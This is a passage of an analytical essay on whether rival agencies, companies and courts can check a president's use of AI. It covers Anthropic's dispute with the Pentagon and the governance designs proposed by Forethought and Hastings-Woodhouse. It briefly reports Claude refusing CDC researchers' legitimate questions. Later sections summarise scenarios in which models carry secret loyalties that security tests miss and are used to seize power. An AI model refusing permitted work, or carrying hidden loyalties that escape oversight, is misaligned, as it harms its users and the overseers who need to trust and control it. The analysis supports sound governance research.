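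Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, and it could not see how the military used Claude Gov, the version of Claude it supplied for national security work. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not intervene.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that surveillance law had not been written for what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Pentagon officials told the New York Times that Anthropic had first presented 25 pages of restrictions, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and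 China may thwart it* (2026).

Anthropic seemed in a strong position in February 2026. Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and American forces had used it during the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. According to the account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply-chain risk and so shutting it out of defence work, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production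 Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company and allowed six months for another provider to take over, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

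### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. The company therefore had to fight one case in California and another in Washington, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the Washington appeals court. In March a California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's wider ban. In April the Washington court declined to pause the other designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

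On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, without giving it a chance to respond. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo. Its main argument had been that Anthropic could secretly get into models it had already delivered, but the government no longer claimed this. Pentagon officials had also kept negotiating right after the blacklisting and told Anthropic they were "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could impose these broader penalties on a critic.

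The Washington court ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. The outcome differed from the California case partly because the statutes are worded differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority therefore decided that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

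The two courts also seem to have read the same evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what was probably the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Researchers there were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

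As a result, Trump's ban on other agencies using Anthropic remains blocked, but the Pentagon can keep the company out of its own contracts. After one of the rulings against the Pentagon, Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*), which was correct because the second designation still stood. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

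Judge Lin stopped Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic after the company sued. No agency is known to have contested the ban in court or in Congress, though several wanted Anthropic's models. An agency would also have had a weaker case, because Lin ruled for Anthropic mainly on the ground that the First Amendment protects private critics of the government. The Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the amendment does not protect officials from discipline for what they say as part of their jobs.

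### The Air Force tells contractors to wait

The deadline for removing Claude from military work kept changing. Hegseth's six-month deadline was 27 August, but two memos from the Pentagon's chief information officer moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo, dated a week after Lin's first ruling, no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. The Air Force took another seven weeks to issue its own order, less than a page long. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory gave contractors until 1 August to report any use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them.

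Within about a month, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove any Anthropic products for now. It warned that the guidance could change again, depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the pause was temporary and the order to remove the products was absolute.

The court cases explain the pause better than a military service's resistance to the secretary, even given the unexplained seven-week delay before it. The pause came while the Pentagon was waiting for rulings that might have forced it to undo the whole effort. The laboratory had also set its contractors a deadline four weeks earlier than the Pentagon's, which suggests it wasn't trying to protect Anthropic.

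The Pentagon meanwhile found other models. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the department announced deals with other companies, which accepted "any lawful use", in the words of a New York Times report excerpted by Currier (2026). By August, officials said, the Pentagon had replaced Claude in nearly 100% of the military systems that had used it, including Maven.

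Anthropic's refusal therefore set the Pentagon's work back about five months. It did not bar AI from the two uses Anthropic had objected to, because the new suppliers' terms allow any lawful use.

### Why the NSA kept Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, less than two months after Trump's ban, and gave about 40 organisations access. The NSA was one of them, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon was therefore telling judges that Anthropic was a security risk while one of its own agencies used the company's newest model. Anthropic also placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help, according to a Financial Times report described in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

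The NSA wanted Mythos because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The agency used it to test the military's networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it.

The NSA's use of Mythos was probably a permitted exception rather than resistance. Officials told the New York Times that the agency had been "allowed" to use the model on an "experimental" basis. The White House wanted the model too, and was negotiating with Anthropic by 16 April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Amodei met Wiles and Bessent the next day. By the end of the month, White House officials were working on a plan to bring the company back, and agencies across the government were asking for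 access (Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026)). Lin had already blocked Trump's wider ban, so the main obstacle was the Pentagon's own designation. Hegseth could have ordered the NSA to stop using the model.

The NSA also seems to have accepted losing access. After Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, some of its analysts learned they could no longer use Mythos 5, a later version. They may have kept access to earlier versions under existing arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). There are no reports that the agency fought the decision.

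It is unclear who gave permission, or when. The NSA may have started using Mythos quietly and won approval once the model had proved useful. That would have been a mild form of defiance, but in pursuit of something the White House also wanted. In May, Michael said there was nothing Anthropic could do to regain favour "at the Department of War". The exception let him and Hegseth keep punishing the company without giving up its most useful product.

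The June cut-off also showed how little control the NSA had over a model it depended on. The agency has a large budget and data that nobody else can collect, but it lost access to Mythos 5 because Commerce sent a letter to a private company.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has more computers of its own. Trump made them central to the Genesis Mission, which he launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order made the secretary of energy responsible for carrying out the mission within the department and gave general leadership to Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the mission. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

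The main piece of the mission is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, many of them at the department's 17 laboratories. Trump's order gave the department 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. If it succeeds, researchers will be able to use data and machines from several laboratories in one place. Whoever runs the platform would also no longer have to ask each laboratory for what it holds, so the laboratories would be less able to cause delays.

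In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million for the first projects, including shared computing, AI models for science and automated laboratories. In July 2026 it announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The mission relies on these pledges for computing and access to models, so it depends on many of the same companies as the Pentagon does.

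Congress has been less generous than the companies, and some reports have accused Gil's office of diverting money from other research to Genesis. Zhang reports that Gil disputes this. Congress funds much of the department's research in large accounts and leaves officials some choice of projects within each. If the reports are right, Genesis grew at the expense of the department's other scientists, and the White House did not need a new appropriation or another department's money.

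The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) does most of the Energy Department's secret work. It maintains the country's nuclear warheads and oversees the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Its computers include El Capitan at Livermore, which was the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened. In 2025 OpenAI put one of its models on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos that the laboratory then moved to a classified network. The NNSA has also tested whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Few other organisations could do this, because a tester has to know secret weapon designs to tell whether an answer is right.

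Congress gave the NNSA some independence inside the Energy Department. By law, its staff and contractors take orders from the secretary through the NNSA's own administrator, and from no other official in the department. Gil therefore can't order Livermore to use El Capitan for Genesis. But the secretary can, and the president can dismiss both the secretary and the administrator, so the law protects the weapons laboratories much less from the president than from rivals in their own department.

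### Could a laboratory contractor refuse?

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, but their contracts leave them much less room to turn down a task than Anthropic had. The department and the contractor normally agree each year on the work, the schedule and the cost. If they can't agree, a standard clause lets the department's contracting officer set the terms alone. Another lets the officer order extra work within the general scope of the contract. A contractor can dispute payment, but it can't lawfully decline a legal task within that scope just because it disapproves.

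A contractor can refuse to break the law, because its contracts require it to obey the law, and it can object that a task is outside their scope. A university that runs a physics laboratory would have a good case if officials told it to track the president's political opponents. A secret order to adapt a language model for "threat analysis" would be harder to refuse, because the contractor might not know what the model was for. Government lawyers would probably also assure the contractor that the work was legal.

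Individual scientists have some protection too. The department's rules forbid contractors to retaliate against employees who report substantial violations of law to the department or to members of Congress, although classified information must go through approved channels. The protection for refusing to take part is narrower. It covers violations of federal health and safety law and a reasonable fear of serious injury, and would not obviously extend to illegal surveillance.

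A contractor can also leave when its contract ends. That can embarrass a president, but the contractor can't take the lab's supercomputers with it. AT&T ran Sandia for more than four decades and gave it up in 1993, when Martin Marietta took over. The government owned the buildings and equipment, and most of the staff stayed.

The Pentagon and intelligence agencies generally need the Energy Department's approval to get help from one of its laboratories. The secretary of energy can therefore refuse another department, but would find it harder to refuse the president.

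### What the president could get elsewhere

The Pentagon and the Energy Department can nearly substitute for each other in ordinary office work, coding or analysis, because both can get commercial models, including new ones soon after release. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that his department had recently started using a Google model within four days of its commercial release.

Secret data are harder to replace. An AI system that designed nuclear warheads would need the weapons laboratories' records of past designs and tests. One that searched Americans' international calls would need data from the NSA or another agency with similar records. The laboratories and the NSA cannot replace each other for such tasks, at least until they share their data. A president who wanted to monitor Americans might not need secret data, since agencies can buy records of people's movements and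 internet use from commercial brokers.

The Energy Department's El Capitan supercomputer has about 45,000 AI-capable processors, while the largest commercial AI sites have hundreds of thousands of chips. The department could run an existing model on its own machines for a limited number of users, but it would struggle to train new frontier models at the companies' scale. In 2025 it announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia processors at its Argonne laboratory, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. A president would therefore find it harder to do without the technology companies than without any one department.

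So far, private ownership has limited Trump more than rivalry between agencies has. Anthropic publicly refused his terms, took him to court and got his government-wide ban blocked. Agencies competed for Anthropic's models, but none is known to have refused an order in the dispute.

Even so, private ownership protected Anthropic better than it protected the public from the uses Anthropic feared. When several companies offer good enough models, the Pentagon can turn to another if one refuses. If each of its eight suppliers had a 70% chance of refusing some improper request, and each decided independently, all eight would refuse only about 6% of the time. The companies would be a much stronger check if they agreed on the same restrictions, or if one had a model so far ahead that nobody else's would do.

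A company's power also depends on whether the government already has a copy of the model. The company can withhold a model it runs on its own computers, or refuse to supply the next version, but it has little power over a copy on a classified network. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude Gov, so if an official had broken the two restrictions, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

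The government has found it easier to exclude a company than to force it to cooperate. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic, but it gives Hegseth no right to take Claude. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers. He never carried out the threat, so it is untested whether the Act could also make a company drop restrictions on use or train a new model without them. Even if it could, the president would still need people who know how to build the models, and most of them work for the companies. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, and some might resign if the government took over their work.

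## Scenarios and designs for a single AI project, and agencies staffed by AI

Resignations restrain a government only while it needs the people who resign. If AI systems could do the work of scientists, analysts and soldiers, a president could lose everyone who objected to an order and still carry it out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, explains how this could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

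### Replacing the people who can refuse

Every ruler, even a dictator, needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Sufficiently capable AI would remove this dependence. A leader has to earn the loyalty of human staff and can lose it, but developers could train an AI workforce to obey one person whatever he asked. A president with no plans for a coup might want this simply because he was tired of officials who stall. As commander-in-chief, he also has a respectable reason to ask that military systems follow his orders, and in a war or another emergency, few people might have time to argue.

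Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems would add to a president's advantage. Forethought expects developers to keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, from the public and perhaps from many of their own staff. A president could demand access to them on national security grounds. He could then ask AI systems which officials to replace and which legal loopholes to exploit, while Congress and the courts had nothing as good. A single national project would make this easier, because it would have no competitors and so less reason to share its best models.

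A hypothetical example shows how much replacing staff with AI could matter. Suppose an improper operation needs twenty employees of one agency, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that none of them does so is about 36%. If AI does the work of eighteen of them, the chance that neither of the remaining two refuses or leaks is about 90%.

An agency staffed entirely by AI systems loyal to the president would be a rival in name only, even if it had its own budget, statutes and computers and held something the president needed. It would always hand that over, so its chance of refusing in the five-agency calculation would be zero.

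The argument depends on AI far more capable than any available in April 2025, when Forethought published the argument. Its most alarming form also depends on robots that can replace soldiers. But a president who wanted to monitor his opponents would need analysts and lawyers more than infantry, so AI could weaken civilian agencies' ability to check him well before it changed the army.

Human staff are also not always a reliable check. Weinberger opposed the arms sales to Iran but still released the missiles, and the CIA opened mail for twenty years. But a president can't be sure in advance who will refuse, and one refusal at the right moment may be enough to stop him. AI staff trained to obey him would remove that uncertainty.

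Until robots can maintain data centres, a president using loyal AI will also depend on the people who operate the data centres it runs in, most of whom work for companies. They could cut off his access, but there would be few of them, and they might see nothing unusual in what he was doing.

### Three written scenarios

In one of Forethought's short fictional scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and insists that they prioritize his directives, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him continue. The resignations are the weakest grade of check, and they fail here because he no longer needs the people who left.

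Another scenario begins in 2030, when the government puts all frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus". Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later model. Security tests miss it, and the armed forces buy drones and tanks that obey him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

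In this scenario, the rivalry between the project and the Pentagon makes matters worse. It gives Reeves his motive, and the Pentagon can't detect what he has done because it has no comparable AI. The president loses power along with everyone else, so secret loyalties give presidents a self-interested reason to want some independent control over a national project.

In a third scenario, the government has centralised AI development, and the president and a few senior officials keep its best hacking tools to themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into the military's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law without having to persuade any generals.

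These scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is. Their writers decided what every character did, so nobody playing a general or a company executive could try a countermove. An exercise with separate players for the president, the agencies and the company would be a stronger test, though players who risk nothing may refuse or obey more readily than real officials would.

### When agencies run on AI

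AI could change how agencies compete even if nobody wanted to seize power. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect that once AI matches human experts, governments will by default give most administrative tasks to "artificial bureaucrats", and civil servants will mainly supervise them. The authors see benefits, including faster work and more consistent decisions, but doubt that AI systems would reliably share the loyalties that officials bring to their jobs.

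They also point out that nobody can punish an AI system the way they could punish a person. Hoover asked for Mitchell's authorisation partly because he was afraid of being caught. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose, so it would ask for authorisation only if somebody had trained it to.

An agency might keep its offices and hierarchy and fill the posts with AI agents. Or it might become one large AI system that copies itself as needed and shares information among the copies. Bullock and colleagues warn that if several agencies used the same underlying model, its mistakes could spread through all of them. They think very few people would end up with control unless governments deliberately divided it.

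The president might still benefit from rivalry in such a government. He could have one copy of an AI argue for the Energy Department and another for the Pentagon, and learn the weaknesses of each side's case. Partisan advocates help a decision-maker similarly in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Human advocates can also refuse to carry out the decision, but the AI copies might not refuse. AI could therefore preserve the information that rival agencies give a president while removing their power to block him.

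Bullock and colleagues hope that AI will also carry out the wishes of elected legislators more faithfully than officials do. But AI could be just as obedient to the president, who often disagrees with Congress, so someone would have to decide whose instructions take priority.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could instead train government AI to put the law above anyone's instructions, an approach called law-following AI. If it worked, it could be a stronger check on a president than human officials are. Threats of dismissal would not work, and every copy would refuse the same unlawful order, so a president could not find a willing agency by going from one to another.

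Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports the approach but lists basic questions that researchers still have to answer: which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an action would break one, and where they should be compulsory.

The hardest problem is deciding what an unclear law means. Davidson and his colleagues consider three methods, and each could give someone too much power or lead to bad decisions:

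- The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The writers might then have intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- It could predict how a committee or court would rule. If it always deferred to the committee, the committee could seize power.
- It could interpret the text for itself. It might then accept a loophole that no one had foreseen.

They recommend testing models on as many difficult cases as possible before anyone relies on them, including absurd ones.

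American history suggests that it matters whose interpretation of the law an AI system follows. Huston admitted in writing that opening mail was illegal, so a system that followed the statutes would probably have refused to do it. A system that treated opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel as binding would have relied on Bybee's torture memo until Goldsmith withdrew it. Trump's 2025 order on legal interpretation gives agencies an argument for training their systems to defer to him and the attorney general in the same way. Systems trained this way would refuse a rogue official but obey a president whose attorney general was willing to declare his orders legal.

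An AI system, like an official who sees only one part of a secret operation, may know too little to recognise a crime. Forethought therefore recommends that AI projects keep logs and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions. It also recommends that AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. These measures help only if someone outside the president's control receives the reports they produce.

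A president can replace a model that refuses his orders without a Senate vote. The Pentagon took only about five months to replace Claude in nearly all its systems. A model's refusal would constrain him only if a statute required law-following AI and someone outside the executive branch could check which model an agency was running. Forethought notes that only a Pentagon directive now governs autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time.

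### Which remedies require consent

Forethought's other proposals vary in how much they would restrain a president. Some would require him to get someone's consent, while others would only let more people know what he was doing.

The strongest design would limit how many autonomous weapons one person could command. In one version, each junior officer controls a small group of machines, so a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. In another, the machines act as one force, but several people must approve their orders, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. Both versions create officials whose consent the president needs. He could replace an officer who refused, but he could not dismiss a judge, so the court's veto would be much harder to overcome.

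Buying military AI from several developers mainly protects against abuse by the developers. If one of them had built a secret loyalty into its machines, it would control only part of the force, and other developers' systems could be used to detect misconduct, an arrangement that resembles counterbalancing. But a president who wanted obedient machines could turn to whichever developer would supply them, unless an operation needed systems from all of them.

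Congress, the courts and outside auditors could also have access to the strongest models. Forethought proposes giving trusted institutions the same level of access as the head of state or, failing that, letting them monitor how others use the models. This would help the institutions notice and respond to misuse, but the president would not need their permission to act.

In 2025 Forethought considered contracts between companies and the government especially promising, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since shown that such terms restrain the government only while it has no good substitute for the supplier.

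Forethought advises governments not to centralise AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks, and to prefer partnerships with companies over nationalisation. Following this advice would keep some control outside the executive branch. Forethought also suggests an international agreement like the one that gave Britain a veto over the atomic bomb. A president cannot dismiss a foreign prime minister who holds such a veto, but these agreements may not last, as the British veto ended after five years.

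### A board for a centralised project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) instead assumes that the government has already centralised development, without saying whether it should, and asks how to make the project safer. Her main concerns are misuse and losing control of the AI. She leaves the concentration of power outside her scope, so she does not claim that her design would restrain a president, but she describes it in enough detail to assess whether it would.

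A civilian board of technical experts would oversee the project. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or block the training of larger models and their use for certain kinds of research. The project would need the board's approval before training began, after the first stage of training, before using a model internally, and before giving a model access to more data, systems or computing power. At each point, technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

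Any technical employee could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model in case the model learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt on his own. Separate teams would audit the project's safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe.

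The table asks whether a president who wanted to misuse the project could get round each part.

| Part | Could he dismiss its people? | Could he bypass it? | Could he starve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Probably, but he would need the Senate to replace them | Yes, by misusing a model it had approved | Perhaps, by delaying its money or leaving seats empty |
| Staff power to pause | Yes, or he could screen them for loyalty | Yes, because it covers training and not use | Yes, by replacing staff with AI |
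| Special inspector general | Yes, after notifying Congress | Partly, by withholding secret records | Partly, by delaying money and appointments |
| Risk monitoring team | Yes | Yes, because its estimates bind nobody | Yes |
| Dissent channel | Yes, by removing objectors or reviewers | Yes, by ignoring its findings | Yes, by leaving reviewers' posts empty |

The board is the only part whose consent the project would need. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members much as presidents appoint members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Each of those bodies has up to five members, whom the Senate must confirm. No more than three members of the safety board can come from one party.

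Since the ruling in *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire members of such a board, so the voting rule would matter a great deal. If Congress required four votes to approve a model, however many seats were filled, and the president fired two opponents, the three remaining members could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But if Congress required four fifths of the members then serving, he could fire them and win a unanimous vote from the other three. Congress would also need to stop him from appointing temporary members.

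A larger gap is that the board would judge whether a model was technically safe, not what the government used it for. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role to keep it from becoming too powerful. A president who wanted to use an approved model to track his opponents might therefore not need the board's vote. The requirement for approval before a model gets new data could close part of this gap, because a surveillance system needs access to people's messages. For that to work, Congress would have to let the board consider why the project wanted the data.

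The staff's power to pause would at best cause a delay. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. The power works only while people do the research, and she expects AI to take over much of that work. If AI made research thirty times faster, people might have to do at least thirty times as much reviewing to keep up. She proposes that the project cap how much AI can speed up its research and that the board limit how much authority AI systems receive.

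Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency warning system might help the president more than it restrained him. She models it on CRITIC, which the government created in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But in 1979 only the NSA could send the messages, and she would use the NSA again. If every warning also went to a congressional committee, the system would become a form of disclosure.

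The dissent channel would have to resolve disagreements as well as record them. A panel would review each complaint, employees could appeal, and a representative could speak for those who wished to remain anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, as saying that no one has tested whether existing law protects people who use such channels. She suggests changing the law to cover them and to protect anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

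She also wants the government to plan for an "internal coup" by people inside the project. The plan could include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. It might stop someone like the fictional Reeves, but it would be much less useful against a president, because he would command the forces that were supposed to intervene.

Congress could protect itself better with a sunset clause, which ends the project's legal authority on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Forethought lists such clauses among the features to draft now, because a government setting up a project in a crisis will probably use whatever plan is available. A sunset clause would reverse the problem Katyal described, in which a president can veto a bill that restricts him, because he cannot veto Congress's failure to renew his authority. But a frightened Congress might renew it anyway.

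### The case for unified control

Spreading a project among rival agencies also has drawbacks, and the largest is probably weaker security. Suppose each agency with a copy of a model has a 5% chance of having it stolen by spies in a given year. If five agencies have copies and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 23%. Spies need only one copy, so lax security at one agency could defeat the precautions of the other four.

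Competition could also weaken safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. Two agencies that wanted the same mission could reason the same way, and each might skip a safety test because it expected the other to. A single project could set common limits at which it would stop training. No domestic competitor would overtake it when it stopped, though it might still worry about foreign ones.

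A unified project could also move faster, because it could pool chips that rival agencies would divide, and it could make decisions without waiting for those agencies to agree. If one person had full authority, Congress and voters would also know whom to blame. Kagan made a similar argument for presidential control in general, but Katyal's objection about secrecy applies to a classified project too.

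Barnett and Scher compare the risks of a national project with those of private development under light regulation. They think a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, partly because fewer people would have dangerous models. But they rate the risks of war and of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable authoritarian regime, as high for a national project and medium for private development. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high for both. These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher would rather halt frontier development altogether, but the ratings suggest that central control may protect models from outsiders while making misuse by an insider more dangerous.

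If a single project supplied AI to every agency, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect the whole government.

Most of the security benefits come from keeping few copies of the model at few sites, which does not require giving one person the power to use it. A project could keep its model in one place and still need a vote from an outside board, or a court order, before anyone connected it to Americans' messages. Auditors would need access to the model, which would add some risk of theft, and decisions would take longer. The delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so Congress might allow the president to act first and seek approval within days, though this would give him an incentive to call many things emergencies.
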